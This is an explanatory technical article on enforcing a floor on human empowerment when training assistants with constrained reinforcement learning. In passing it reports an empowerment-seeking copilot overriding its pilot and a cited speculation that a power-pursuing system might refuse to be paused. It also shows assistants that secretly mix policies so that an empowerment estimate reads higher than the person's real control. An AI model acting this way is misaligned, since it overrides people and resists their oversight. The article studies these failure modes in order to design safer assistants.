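# Enforcing a minimum of human empowerment with constrained reinforcement learning

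## What a floor on a person's options is

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program by trial and error. The program receives a number, called the reward, after each action and gradually shifts towards behaviour that earns more reward over time. Researchers have used this method to train assistants, such as programs that move obstacles out of a person's way or share the controls of a simulated spacecraft with a human pilot. Such an assistant can do its task well and still leave the person with little say over what happens next. For example, a calendar program might book every appointment sensibly without giving its owner any part in the choice.

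In constrained reinforcement learning, the program still has to earn as much reward as it can, but it must also keep some other quantity within bounds that the designer sets. That quantity is typically something to keep low, such as collisions or energy use. A floor on human empowerment is a limit of this kind, requiring the assistant to leave the person at least a set amount of ability to affect their own future. No published experiment seems to have trained an assistant under an explicit empowerment floor, so much of the evidence on how to enforce one comes from constrained learning with limits on other quantities.

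"Empowerment" has the technical sense here that Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv gave it in 2005, when they were looking for a general-purpose drive for artificial agents. *Empowerment* (Salge, Glackin and Polani, 2013), a survey of the early work, illustrates the idea with a corkscrew. Most people would rather own one than not, even with no bottle to open, because they value being able to do something whether or not they ever do it.

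### The assistant and the person

An assistant and a person act in the same world. The state s describes everything about the present situation that affects what happens next. When the assistant takes an action a and the person takes an action h, the world moves to a new state s′ with probability P(s′ | s, a, h), and the assistant collects a reward r(s, a). The assistant's policy π(a | s) gives the probability that it takes each action in each state. Training searches for the policy with the highest expected total reward, usually with a discount factor γ slightly below 1 that makes later rewards count for less.

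The person also has a policy, but designers rarely know it, so they have to assume one, called the person model. In *AvE* ("Assistance via Empowerment"), Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020) treat the person's behaviour as part of the environment, so the assistant encounters only its effects. In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) represent the person's policy explicitly and hold it fixed while the assistant learns. They concede that real people may adapt to an assistant that keeps getting in their way.

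### Counting options in bits

Suppose that an observer sees only the later state and tries to work out which action the person took. Mutual information is the average amount, in bits, that the later state reveals about the action:

I(H; S′ | s) = Σ p(h) · P(s′ | s, h) · log₂( P(s′ | s, h) / p(s′ | s) )

The sum runs over all the person's actions h and all later states s′, and p(s′ | s) is the chance of reaching s′ averaged over those actions. If every action leads to the same place, the fraction inside the logarithm is always 1 and the sum is zero. Empowerment is the largest value that this sum can take over all the ways in which the person might choose:

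Emp(s) = max over p(h) of I(H; S′ | s)

In information theory, this maximum is the capacity of a channel whose input is the person's actions and whose output is the later state. Salge and colleagues show that when each action has one certain result, empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of distinct outcomes the person can reach. One outcome gives 0 bits, two give 1 bit and four give 2 bits. Ten doors into the same room give 0 bits because they all lead to one outcome. Noise lowers empowerment, so a person with two buttons, each of which produces the other button's result one time in ten, has about 0.53 bits instead of 1.

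The assistant enters through the probabilities. What the person's action does depends on what the assistant does at the same moment, so the channel averages over the assistant's policy:

P(s′ | s, h) = Σ π(a | s) · P(s′ | s, a, h), summed over the assistant's actions a

Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026) compute the person's capacity this way in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*. A change in the assistant's policy can therefore raise or lower the person's empowerment while the rest of the world stays the same, which is why constraining the assistant can affect that empowerment.

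Effective empowerment is the same mutual information without the maximum, computed under the person's actual or assumed behaviour. It cannot exceed empowerment, which is the maximum over all possible behaviours, including that one. Jung, Polani and Stone (2012), in *Empowerment for Continuous Agent-Environment Systems*, give an example where it is much lower. An agent has 100 actions, of which 99 have the same effect and one has a different effect. Its empowerment is 1 bit because it can choose between two effects. If it picks among the 100 actions uniformly at random, its effective empowerment is less than 0.1 bits, because it takes the one different action only 1% of the time.

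Terms vary between papers. Ji, Levine and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Empowerment*, call the maximum "potential" empowerment, whereas Yang and colleagues use plain "empowerment" to mean the effective kind. Myers and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, chose effective empowerment partly because an assistant in training sees samples of what people do, but not what a more capable person might have done. Definitions also differ on whether the person fixes a sequence of actions in advance or can react along the way, and on how far ahead the later state lies. Estimating any of these quantities in a world too large for counting is a separate problem.

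Neither quantity depends on what the person wants. Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, object to channel capacity on this ground and propose a measure built from the chance of attaining each of many possible goals. Under their measure, someone who can attain any one of k goals for certain has log₂ k bits of power. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues construct cases in which an assistant that maximizes capacity gives the person broad influence over details that serve none of their goals, and passes over an interface that would let them attain all of them. Ji and colleagues support the simpler measure by proving that in worlds with finitely many states, high empowerment guarantees some ability to adapt to a new task, provided that the possible tasks are spread evenly. The guarantee fails when the tasks cluster, and also in continuous worlds, where a state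 can have unlimited empowerment and almost no such ability. A floor in bits thus protects the number of distinguishable outcomes the person can bring about, but whether those outcomes are worth having depends on how the designer describes the states.

### Why a minimum and not a maximum

Most work on empowerment and assistance tries to maximize human empowerment. In *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (2025), for example, a language model learns to write the predictable parts of a text or program and leave the real design decisions to the human. The best-known test of empowerment maximization with real users comes from Du and colleagues, as does the approach's best-known failure.

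Du and colleagues ran their experiment in Lunar Lander, a video game in which the player fires thrusters to set a craft down between two flags. They trained a copilot that shared the controls but could not see where the flags stood. Its reward was the game's reward plus a coefficient times an estimate of the player's empowerment. Calculating empowerment exactly, as a channel capacity, takes too long while a person waits at the controls, so they simulated ten random flights from each state and used the variance of the final positions as the estimate. With a small coefficient of 0.001, twenty participants landed successfully 33% of the time, compared with 17% with a copilot trained without the bonus. When the coefficient was too large, the copilot tended to override the pilot and hover. Du and colleagues conceded that an assistant that mainly optimizes for empowerment can prevent landing altogether.

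Landing is the goal of the game, but it looks like a loss of options because a craft on the ground can no longer go to the many places it could reach from the air. The same problem arises without the variance stand-in. Salge and colleagues had already pointed out that a program that maximizes true capacity will not seek out a goal state whose empowerment is low.

People often have goals that reduce their own options. Myers and colleagues give the example of a family that has a child and afterwards has far fewer choices of where to go on holiday. Few people would want an assistant that discouraged families from having children for that reason. *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025) lists a more speculative possibility, that a system pursuing human power as its objective would sometimes refuse to let people pause it. Maximizing one person's options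 can also reduce someone else's. In Yang and colleagues' simulated grid worlds, an assistant that maximized one user's effective empowerment lowered a bystander's in 27% to 96% of the environments, depending on the conditions. They give the everyday example of a manager's scheduling assistant that keeps reserving the scarce meeting rooms.

Instead of maximizing empowerment alone, a designer can weigh it against the task reward. *A Unified Bellman Optimality Principle Combining Reward Maximization and Empowerment* (Leibfried, Pascual-Díaz and Grau-Moya, 2019) works out the general form, in which an agent maximizes α times reward plus β times its own empowerment. The Lunar Lander bonus applies the same idea to someone else's empowerment. Under such a weighting, a large enough reward outweighs any loss of options. The right weights also depend on the scale of the rewards, so a designer who multiplies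 every reward by ten must find a new β. A floor of 1 bit means the same thing whatever the rewards are. It also removes the incentive behind the hovering copilot, since options above the floor add nothing to the agent's objective.

That last property has a drawback, because an assistant at the floor has no reason to offer one more option, even when it could do so with almost no loss on its task. A floor can still conflict with people's own goals. If a designer requires every state to have more empowerment than a landed craft has, the copilot must again refuse to land. The conflict is limited to goals that would take a person below the floor, so the choice of its height matters. A floor for the user also does nothing for Yang and colleagues' bystander, who would need a separate one.

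### The constraint and its sign

With b for the floor, in bits, the problem reads:

maximize the expected total of γᵗ · r(sₜ, aₜ) over policies π, subject to Emp(sₜ) ≥ b

The phrase "subject to" can mean that the inequality must hold in every state the assistant reaches, on average, or with high probability. Each way of enforcing the floor uses one of these readings.

Safe reinforcement learning, the research area that supplies most of the methods, usually writes its limits the other way up. Each step carries a cost, and the expected total cost must be at most some number d. To fit the floor into this form, let the cost be the shortfall:

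c(s) = max(0, b − Emp(s))

Under a floor of 1 bit, a state with 0.4 bits of empowerment has a shortfall of 0.6 bits, and a state with 3 bits has none. The requirement that empowerment be at least b becomes a requirement that the total shortfall be at most d. Setting d to zero rules out any shortfall, because a quantity that is never negative can average zero only if it is zero practically always. A positive d allows some shortfall, and discounting affects how much. With γ at 0.99, a steady shortfall of 0.01 bits a day adds up to a discounted total of 1 bit.

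Setting the cost to minus empowerment and the limit to minus b fits the same form, but it lets a surplus cancel a deficit. If b is 1 bit, a day at 2 bits followed by a day at 0 bits averages 1 bit and satisfies this constraint, even though the second day falls 1 bit short of the floor.

### A daily appointment

A small invented example is enough to compare the methods. Each day an assistant arranges one appointment for a person, in one of three modes. In "leave" it offers four time slots and the person picks one. In "narrow" it offers two. In "decide" it books a slot itself. The person sees the mode before choosing, always gets the slot they pick, and starts afresh the next day. The reward measures how well the appointment suits the task as the designer defines it, for example by travel time saved, and it is higher when the assistant decides more itself. The floor on the person's empowerment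 is 1 bit.

| Mode | Slots offered | Empowerment (bits) | Shortfall (bits) | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave | 4 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Narrow | 2 | 1 | 0 | 5 |
| Decide | 0 | 0 | 1 | 10 |

Without a floor, the assistant decides every day, which earns it 10 points of reward a day and leaves the person 0 bits. Adding a bonus of one point per bit would not change that, because deciding would still total 10, against 4 and 6 for the other two options. If the floor must hold every day, the assistant's best option is "narrow", which earns 5 points a day less than deciding.

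The person's empowerment depends on whether they see the assistant's mode. Suppose the assistant tosses a coin each day to choose between "leave" and "decide". A person who sees the result has 2 bits on half the days and 0 on the others, or 1 bit on average. Now suppose the person must name a slot without knowing the result, the assistant books one of the four slots at random on "decide" days, and the calendar afterwards shows only the slot. The slot they name is then booked five times in eight, and their empowerment is about 0.45 bits. In the original example, the mode is part of the state, and the relevant empowerment is what the person has when they choose.

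The floor in the example applies to empowerment itself rather than effective empowerment, because effective empowerment depends on the person's habits. Suppose a person picks the earliest slot on nine days out of ten and otherwise picks evenly among the rest. Their effective empowerment is about 0.47 bits under "narrow" and 0.63 under "leave". No mode reaches 1 bit, although the person is free to pick any slot on offer. A floor on effective empowerment would penalize the assistant for the person's habits, and the assistant could avoid the penalty only by pushing the person to choose differently.

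For any mechanism that enforces the floor, we can ask whether the floor holds during training and whether it holds after deployment. An assistant that learns by trial and error on a real person's calendar may leave that person at 0 bits for many days before it stops choosing "decide", and a guarantee about the final policy doesn't help them during that time. After deployment, learning has stopped and the person lives with the final policy. Some mechanisms guarantee that this policy keeps the person at 1 bit or more every day. Others guarantee this only on average, over days or even over the many policies that training passed through, although the person gets only one of those policies.

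## Turning a person's options into a training signal

A floor can constrain an assistant during training only if the training program can calculate the person's empowerment in each state the assistant reaches. In the appointment example, counting slots was enough. Larger environments need an estimate, and researchers have developed several methods. These methods require different knowledge of the environment and the person, and some overestimate the person's influence, which is the most serious kind of error when enforcing a floor.

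### Exact capacity in small models

When the states and actions are few enough to list, a program can compute empowerment exactly with the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm, which Leibfried and colleagues set out for an agent's own actions. Applied to a person, its input is a table of the probabilities P(s′ | s, h), with the assistant's policy already averaged in. The program begins with any guess p(h) that gives every action some chance and then alternates two calculations:

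1. For each later state, find how likely each action is to have led there: q(h | s′) = p(h) · P(s′ | s, h) / p(s′ | s).
2. Give each action the weight exp( Σ P(s′ | s, h) · ln q(h | s′) ), summed over later states, and rescale the weights so that they add up to 1. The result is the new p(h).

Each round gives more weight to actions that an observer could clearly identify from their results, and less to actions that could be confused with others. The mutual information rises towards the capacity, and the error after N rounds is at most proportional to 1/N.

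The table grows quickly if the person acts several times before the later state arrives, because it needs a row for every sequence of actions. Five possible actions over ten steps make about 9.8 million sequences from a single state. In a world without chance, a program can skip the table and count distinct end states. Du and colleagues did this in a small grid where an assistant shifts heavy blocks that trap a simulated person. From each state they sampled 1,000 trajectories and took the logarithm of the number of different arrangements of blocks and person at the end. This count can be too low because sampling can miss arrangements. In a world with chance it can also be too high, because random events that lead to new end states add to the count even if the person had no influence over them.

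### The spread of simulated outcomes

Counting end states also fails when positions are continuous, because no two end states are exactly the same. The Lunar Lander study instead uses the variance of simulated end positions.

Variance can stand in for capacity in bits under two assumptions. The first is that the later position is the person's push plus Gaussian noise, which makes the capacity ½ · log₂(1 + variance from the person / variance from the noise). The second is that the noise is small and the same everywhere, so a state with more spread also has more capacity. Du and colleagues state both assumptions and warn that the method is sensitive to noise that differs between states. For instance, a gusty part of the map would get a high value because the wind scatters the craft, although the wind leaves the pilot with less control.

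Their tests suggest that the stand-in works adequately in simple worlds. For a swinging pendulum, it peaks in the upright position, as true empowerment does. In the block grid, with the person boxed in at the centre, the person reached the goal in every trial with either assistant, taking 4.8 steps on average when the assistant was trained on the count and 6.7 when it was trained on the variance. But when Myers and colleagues raised the number of blocks from two to as many as ten in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, the assistant trained on variance did worse than one that acted at random.

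Setting a floor on variance raises two further problems. Variance is in squared units of distance, so a designer who wants a floor of 1 bit must first work out what spread corresponds to it. In Lunar Lander, the pilot and copilot steer the same craft, so the spread of random flights measures what the craft could do, not how much the pilot controls. A copilot that ignored the pilot entirely would get the same value in the same state as one that didn't.

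### Bounds from above and below

Another approach trains a neural network to guess the person's action from the states before and after it. The better it guesses, the more influence the action must have had. *Social Navigation with Human Empowerment driven Deep Reinforcement Learning* (van der Heiden, Mirus and van Hoof, 2020) applies this to a robot that crosses a space full of pedestrians. The signal is the average of log( q(h | s, s′) / p(h | s) ), where q is the network's guess and p is a model of the person that chooses movements from a bell-shaped distribution. The program adjusts p to make the signal as large as possible.

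This average equals the mutual information when the guesses are perfect and falls below it otherwise. Mutual information under any model of the person is at most the empowerment, so the signal is a lower bound, and a person whose signal is above the floor also has empowerment above it. Another network predicts the next state, so this guarantee applies to the predicted world and is only as reliable as the predictions. Van der Heiden and colleagues used the signal as a weighted bonus, not as a floor. In simulation, the pedestrians reached their goals in 9.1 seconds on average, the same as when they could not see the robot, and in 10.7 seconds with the strongest competing method. The robot took 10.9 seconds instead of 10.6.

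*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* instead uses an upper bound. An action cannot carry more information about the future than there was uncertainty about the action, so a person's effective empowerment cannot exceed the unpredictability of their next words, which a pre-trained language model estimates. This suits an assistant whose job is to write the predictable parts, because a low upper bound proves that little influence is at stake. It does not suit enforcing a minimum, because the bound can be high when the person has no influence. For example, someone who unpredictably names one of four slots to an assistant that ignores them would score 2 bits but have zero empowerment.

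### Contrastive representations

Myers and colleagues' method learns from recordings, without needing a table or a simulator. Each training example contains the state s, the assistant's action a, the person's action h, and a state s⁺ from later in the same recording. The delay before s⁺ is random and averages about 100 steps when γ is 0.99.

Three networks each turn their input into a list of numbers. One takes s, a and h, another takes only s and a, and the last takes the later state. Training is a matching game, in which the networks must pair each starting situation with the later state that really followed it and not with later states from other recordings. They do so by giving true pairs a high inner product, which is the sum of the products of corresponding numbers. With enough training, the inner product approaches the logarithm of how much likelier s⁺ is after that start than in general,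 up to a constant. Subtracting the product without h from the product with h leaves

log( P(s⁺ | s, a, h) / P(s⁺ | s, a) ) + constant

This difference is the assistant's reward for the step. It is large when the person's action affected what followed, and its average is a mutual information between h and s⁺, plus the constant. Training alternates between collecting new recordings, updating the networks and updating the assistant. In one kitchen of Overcooked, a cooperative cooking game with a simulated cook, the resulting assistant scored 91, against 69 for random help and 5 for the variance method. These scores are only indirect evidence that the estimate is accurate, since an assistant can help well even when its estimate in bits is poor.

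Myers and colleagues point out that the constant does no harm when an assistant maximizes the signal. But a floor of 1 bit is meaningless until the designer knows which signal value corresponds to zero empowerment. The designer could measure the signal in a situation where the person clearly has no influence and subtract the result, though the constant may drift as the networks keep training.

The ratio also holds the assistant's action a fixed, while the definition of effective empowerment it is meant to estimate averages over a. When the person does not know what the assistant is about to do, the learned signal therefore describes the influence they would have if they did know, which is never smaller than their actual influence and can be much larger.

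### Counting attainable goals

In *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, Heitzig and Potham measure attainable goals in place of information. The calculation needs a model of the world, a list of possible goals and assumptions about how the person decides. A goal is a set of outcomes that someone might want, and the list covers every way things could turn out. The steps for each state are:

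1. For each goal, rate each of the person's actions by the chance of reaching the goal if the assistant responds in the worst way that its commitments still allow.
2. Predict the person's behaviour as a blend of habit and a tendency to choose highly rated actions, with a setting for how reliably they do so.
3. Calculate the chance V(g) that a person who behaves this way reaches goal g, now under the assistant's actual policy.
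4. Take log₂ of the sum of V(g)^ζ over all goals. In the experiment ζ is 2.

Raising the chances to the power ζ rewards reliability. With ζ = 2, two goals the person is certain to reach contribute 2 to the sum, while four goals that each have a one-half chance contribute only 1 in total.

The worst case in step 1 makes promises matter a great deal. Suppose a calendar assistant always honours the person's choice among four slots but has never promised to, and could book any slot itself. In the worst case no request helps, so the modelled person has no reason to prefer one and picks at random. Each goal then has a one in four chance of being met, the sum is 4 · (1/4)² = 1/4, and the person's power is −2 bits. Once the assistant promises to honour requests, the person's power is 2 bits, although the assistant behaves the same way. Heitzig and Potham say they chose this assumption to encourage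 commitments, not because it is realistic.

The researchers tested the measure in a small grid where a locked door stood between a simulated person and the goal. The assistant did not know the goal, but in all five training runs it fetched the key, unlocked the door and moved out of the way. The measure has not been tested with real people or in a large world, and they call for both kinds of test.

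### Why none of this is an ordinary cost

Constrained reinforcement learning normally assumes that the cost of a step depends only on the state and the assistant's action. Energy use fits this assumption, since moving a block takes the same energy whatever else the assistant might have done. Empowerment violates it, because the channel from the person's actions to a later state averages over everything the assistant might do. If that state is several steps ahead, the channel also depends on the policy in every state on the way. An assistant that follows an instruction may therefore leave the person with 1 bit of empowerment or none, depending on how likely it was to do something else.

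Leibfried and colleagues studied an agent that maximizes reward plus its own empowerment, a signal that also changes with the policy being trained. This takes the problem outside the standard theory, but they prove that unique optimal values exist and that an iterative calculation reaches them. Their result does not carry over to a minimum on someone else's empowerment. Their agent chooses the channel's input, and mutual information is concave in the input, so the maximization is well behaved. An assistant instead shapes the channel itself, and mutual information is convex in the channel.

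*Constructing Privacy Channels from Information Channels* (2019) restates the textbook theorem: for a fixed p(h), mutual information is a convex function of the channel. If the assistant secretly follows one policy with probability w and another the rest of the time, then

I(mixture) ≤ w · I(policy 1) + (1 − w) · I(policy 2)

The inequality holds because an observer who knows both the later state and the policy in force learns at least as much about the person's action as one who knows only the later state. Since the person chose without knowing the policy, the amount the better-informed observer learns is exactly the weighted average on the right. The inequality also holds for empowerment, because no single way of choosing actions does better under any policy than the best way for that policy.

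With an ordinary cost, the cost of a mixture of policies is the weighted average of their costs, so mixing two policies that respect a limit gives another that respects it. But a mixture's empowerment can fall below the weighted average, so two policies that each meet the floor can produce a mixture that breaks it. For a given p(h), the information an observer gains from learning which policy is in force can't exceed the uncertainty about it, in bits, so choosing between two policies by a secret fair coin toss puts empowerment at most 1 bit below the average.

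### Two mixtures

Suppose a person presses left or right to open one of two doors. Under one policy the assistant opens the door they chose, and under another it always opens the opposite door. Either policy gives the person 1 bit of empowerment, because each button opens a different door. If the assistant instead chooses between the two policies by tossing a fair coin before each press, and keeps the result secret, each door opens half the time whatever the person presses, and their empowerment falls to 0 bits.

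*On the Information Loss of the Max-Log Approximation in BICM Systems* (2014), a study of digital communication, gives the condition under which secretly mixing policies loses no information, for two actions with noisy results where every result is possible after either action. The mixture loses none exactly when each result is equally strong evidence for the same action under every policy. Suppose obeying and swapping both go wrong one time in ten. An open left door is then nine-to-one evidence for a left press under obeying and for a right press under swapping, so the even mixture again leaves the person with no empowerment.

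A calendar assistant can do the same kind of harm less completely. Say that the person requests one of four slots, and that the assistant secretly honours the request half the time and otherwise books nine o'clock. Honouring the request is worth 2 bits and always booking nine o'clock is worth 0, so the two modes average 1 bit. For the mixture, the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm starts from an even choice among the slots, which gives 0.80 bits. It settles on requesting nine o'clock one time in seven and each other slot two times in seven. The weights before rescaling are then 1/4 for nine o'clock and 1/2 for each of the others, and the capacity is the base-2 logarithm of their sum:

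log₂(1/4 + 3 · 1/2) = log₂ 1.75 ≈ 0.81 bits

The person has more than the 0.45 bits they had when the assistant filled in slots at random, because any appointment later than nine proves that their request affected the outcome. Their empowerment is still below a floor of 1 bit.

An observant person can work out which mode the assistant is in if the mode lasts. For example, if a mixture policy picks one trained policy at deployment and keeps it, the person can identify that policy at the first door. Learning can only help so much if the mode can change at any time. Lomnitz and Feder (2012), in *Universal communication part II*, summarize their earlier result on sending messages through an unknown sequence of channels, with feedback on what arrived. The sender can reach the capacity of the average channel, and no scheme that must work for every sequence can guarantee more. For the two doors,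 that capacity is zero.

The signals differ in these cases. The table assumes a person who chooses evenly and fully trained networks with the constant removed. For goal-based power, it assumes a perfectly rational person who knows the assistant's rule but not the result of its coin toss.

| What the assistant does | Empowerment (bits) | Unpredictability of the request | Contrastive signal | Goal-based power (ζ = 2) |
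|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always honours one of four slots | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Always books nine o'clock | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Secret coin between these two | 0.81 | 2 | 1 | 0.81 |
| Secret coin between obeying and swapping two doors | 0 | 1 | 1 | −1 |

The two values of 0.81 agree by coincidence. With ζ at 1, the goal-based power in that row would be 1.32 bits. This is consistent with a proof by Heitzig and Potham that power at ζ = 1 is never below empowerment when a fully rational person makes a single choice and their goals are single outcomes. Their measure has the mixing problem too, since obeying and swapping each give the person 1 bit of power once they know the rule. The contrastive signal is 1 bit for both coin tosses, so both would satisfy a floor of 1 bit on that signal.

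### Four remedies and what each preserves

The simplest remedy is for the assistant to announce its mode before the person acts, as in the original appointment example. If a fixed rule then governs the assistant's response, the person's empowerment depends only on the state and the announced mode. Announcing is an action, so the shortfall becomes an ordinary cost and every guarantee for constrained Markov decision processes applies. Both coin tosses then satisfy an average floor of 1 bit, although a floor that must hold every day still rules out the days when the calendar assistant books nine o'clock. The remedy works cleanly only when the later state comes before the next announcement. If that state is a week ahead, the person's influence depends on modes the assistant has yet to choose, so their empowerment again depends on the assistant's policy.

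A designer can also freeze the signal by computing the person's empowerment once, assuming that the assistant follows a fixed reference policy such as doing nothing, and using those values throughout training. Leibfried and colleagues show that a precomputed signal of this kind gives an ordinary decision problem, in their case for an agent's own empowerment. The guarantees still hold, but they apply to the options the person would have if the assistant followed the reference policy from now on. The frozen signal reflects lasting changes. In an example from Yang and colleagues, two agents are in locked rooms and only one has a key. An assistant that took the key away would lower the frozen signal. However, the signal does not reflect what the assistant does with the person's next request. If the reference policy obeys, the secret coin toss between the doors still scores 1 bit at every step.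 Yang and colleagues use a no-assistance reference differently, as a baseline for measuring how much influence a bystander loses under the learned policy.

Recomputing the signal as the policy changes, as Myers and colleagues do, keeps it up to date but gives up the guarantees, because each round of training uses values computed from the previous policy. Suppose that the calendar assistant does not reveal its mode, so every day begins in the same state, and that the program assigns that state a single empowerment value. After a period in which the assistant honours requests, the value is 2 bits and the shortfall is zero whatever the assistant does, so it learns to take the decisions itself. The next value is 0 bits and the shortfall is 1 bit whatever the assistant does, so it has no reason to change back, because the penalty depends on the state and not on the action that caused the harm.

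The contrastive method avoids this problem because it holds the assistant's action fixed, so its signal is 2 bits for honouring a request and 0 for ignoring it. Holding the action fixed also makes the method overlook secret mixing. Heitzig and Potham recompute as well, and are unsure whether their learning procedure always converges. They keep the assistant's policy somewhat random so that a small change in the estimates cannot flip its behaviour. However training goes, the designer can then fix the final policy and compute the person's empowerment under it. This check is valid for the policy the person will live with, but it does not protect anyone the assistant practised on during training.

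The last option is to treat the constraint as nonlinear. The mutual information is convex here, so it never falls below its tangents. A program can replace it with its tangent at the current policy, which is linear, and look for the best policy whose tangent value meets the floor. That policy's true mutual information is at least as high, so it meets the floor too. The program then repeats this from the new policy, a technique called the convex–concave procedure.

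In the two-door example, suppose the assistant obeys with probability x and earns more reward for swapping. If the person presses each button half the time, a floor of 0.5 bits on mutual information requires x to be at least 0.89 or at most 0.11. Starting from x = 0.99, the tangent constraint allows x to fall to about 0.93, and further rounds bring it closer to 0.89 without crossing it. Every policy in this sequence therefore meets the floor, provided the starting policy does and the program has the correct transition probabilities. Empowerment is at least the mutual information under any one way of choosing buttons, so it meets the floor too.

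The search stays on the side where it began. When x is below 0.11, the person also has at least half a bit, because the assistant nearly always does the opposite of what they ask. The assistant would earn more reward there, but the tangents never lead the search to that region. The argument also needs the channel to be linear in the policy, which is true for a single step. Over several steps the assistant's probabilities multiply one another, so the tangent can lie above the true value. No published work seems to have tried the procedure with a person's empowerment as the constraint.

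## A floor on average empowerment: the constrained Markov decision process

If the assistant announces its mode before the person acts, the person's empowerment at that moment depends only on the state and the assistant's action. Let e(s, a) be that empowerment in bits. A designer can then write the floor into a constrained Markov decision process (CMDP), a sequential decision problem with a reward to maximize and limits on other expected totals:

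maximize E[ Σ γᵗ · r(sₜ, aₜ) ] over policies π, subject to E[ Σ γᵗ · e(sₜ, aₜ) ] ≥ B

E is the average over the random parts of a run, which are the starting state, the responses of the world and the person, and the assistant's choices if its policy is random. A floor of b bits a step corresponds to a discounted total of B = b / (1 − γ). With a discount factor of γ = 0.99, a floor of 1 bit a step gives B = 100 bits.

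### From policies to visits

Both totals depend on the policy in a complicated way, because an action today changes which states come up later. They depend in a much simpler way on the occupancy measure, which counts how often the assistant takes each action in each state and gives later visits less weight:

ρ(s, a) = Σ γᵗ · P(sₜ = s, aₜ = a), summed over all steps t

The expected total reward is the sum of ρ(s, a) · r(s, a) over all pairs, and the same formula with e in place of r gives the total empowerment. A designer can therefore search for the best visits first and work out the policy afterwards. Tercan and Ozay (2025), in *Initial Distribution Sensitivity of Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, write this search as a linear program, an optimization problem whose objective and constraints are all weighted sums of the unknowns:

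maximize Σ ρ(s, a) · r(s, a)

subject to Σ ρ(s′, a) = μ(s′) + γ · Σ ρ(s, a) · P(s′ | s, a) for every state s′

and Σ ρ(s, a) · e(s, a) ≥ B, with every ρ(s, a) ≥ 0

The last line sets the floor on average empowerment. The middle line is the flow constraint, which requires the visits to each state s′ to equal the probability μ(s′) of starting there plus the discounted arrivals from all states. The sum on the left runs over actions, and the sum on the right runs over states and actions. Without this constraint, the solution could put every visit in the state with the highest reward, even if no policy could visit it that often.

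Dividing the visits to each state-action pair by the total visits to that state gives the policy π(a | s) = ρ(s, a) / Σ ρ(s, a′), summed over all actions a′. If a state has no visits, the policy never reaches it and any action will do. This policy uses only the current state, but remembering the past would not improve the totals. The blog post *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020) proves that for any policy that uses the whole history, some policy that uses only the current state has the same occupancy measure, and hence the same totals.

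The linear program has one unknown for every pair of state and action, so it suits small models. In larger environments the assistant has to learn the policy by trial and error, for instance using Lagrangian relaxation with an adjustable multiplier.

### Why the best policy may toss a coin

If a linear program has a solution, it has one at a corner of the permitted region, where the number of positive unknowns is at most the number of constraints. The lecture notes *Linear programming formulation* use this fact to show that an ordinary decision problem needs no randomness. There is one flow constraint per state, so each state the assistant visits gets exactly one action. A floor adds one constraint and so allows one more positive unknown, which means the assistant may have to choose between two actions at random in one state. *Constrained discounted dynamic programming* (1996) proves more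 generally that a problem with M limits has an optimal policy that uses at most M more actions than a policy without randomness.

The daily appointment has only one state, so the program reduces to choosing the share of days on which the assistant leaves, narrows or decides. Deciding earns 10 points. Leaving earns 8 points less and gives the person 2 bits, a loss of 4 points per bit. Narrowing earns 5 points less and gives 1 bit, a loss of 5 points per bit. Meeting the floor of 1 bit a day on average therefore lowers the reward by at least 4 points a day, so no policy that meets it can average more than 6. The assistant averages exactly 6 by leaving on half the days and deciding on the other half.

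Always narrowing earns 5 and is the best deterministic policy that depends only on the state. Under the constraint, a policy that gives the person no say on half the days therefore beats one that offers two slots every day. The person's average of 1 bit comes entirely from the days with four slots. This result depends on the rewards. If narrowing earned 7 points instead of 5, it would give up only 3 points per bit, and the best assistant would narrow every day.

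People may object to chance deciding how much control they get. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* raises a similar worry about websites that show customers different things at random, which makes it hard to explain or reproduce what happened. But ruling out randomness makes the mathematics harder. Checking whether any deterministic policy meets two limits is NP-hard, so no known algorithm does it quickly for all large problems. With random policies and a single floor, the check is easy, because the designer can solve an ordinary MDP with empowerment as the reward and see whether the best total reaches B.

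A fixed schedule sometimes avoids the problem. *Randomized and Past-Dependent Policies for Markov Decision Processes with Multiple Constraints* shows that, with a single constraint on an undiscounted long-run average, a round-robin policy does as well as any random one. The calendar assistant could leave the choice to the person on odd days and decide for them on even days. The person would still have no say half the time, but they would know in advance which days they could decide.

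### Early options can pay for later ones

With discounting, a bit of empowerment tomorrow counts for less than a bit today. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) describes the discount factor as setting an effective horizon of about 1 / (1 − γ) steps, which is 100 days when γ is 0.99. Days after the first year then carry less than 3% of the total weight combined.

Suppose the assistant offers four slots on each of the first 69 days and decides every appointment after that. The discounted total of the person's empowerment is

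2 · (1 + 0.99 + 0.99² + … + 0.99⁶⁸) = 200 · (1 − 0.99⁶⁹) ≈ 100.03 bits

The plan meets the floor of 100, although the person has no say from day 70 onwards, however long they use the assistant. Its total reward is 599.9 points, against 600 for the daily coin toss. If the assistant's decisions became slightly more rewarding over time, say because it learned the person's habits, the plan would earn more than the coin toss. Leaving the decision to the person would then give up the least reward in the early days, so the best policy would put all the person's options there. Raising γ to 0.999 only postpones the day the person loses their say to about day 694.

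*Constrained discounted dynamic programming* also shows that some optimal policies randomize only a limited number of times over a whole run, a property its abstract calls aesthetically pleasing. With one constraint, the plan above is nearly such a policy. Adding a weighted coin toss on day 69 would lower the person's total to exactly 100 bits and raise the reward to exactly 600. The person is much better off under a policy that keeps randomizing forever.

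A designer might instead discount the person's options more slowly than the reward, to protect the distant future. *Constrained Markov Decision Models with Weighted Discounted Rewards* covers such problems and proves that, if any policy meets the limits, some optimal policy becomes fixed and non-random after a certain step. In the appointment example, let γ be 0.99 for the reward and 0.999 for empowerment, so that a floor of 1 bit a day becomes a total of 1,000. Giving the person a choice early loses more reward per bit counted towards the floor than giving it later, so the assistant waits. It decides every appointment for the first 692 days, leaving the person no say for almost two years. On the next day it chooses at random between deciding and offering four slots, and from then on it offers four slots every day.

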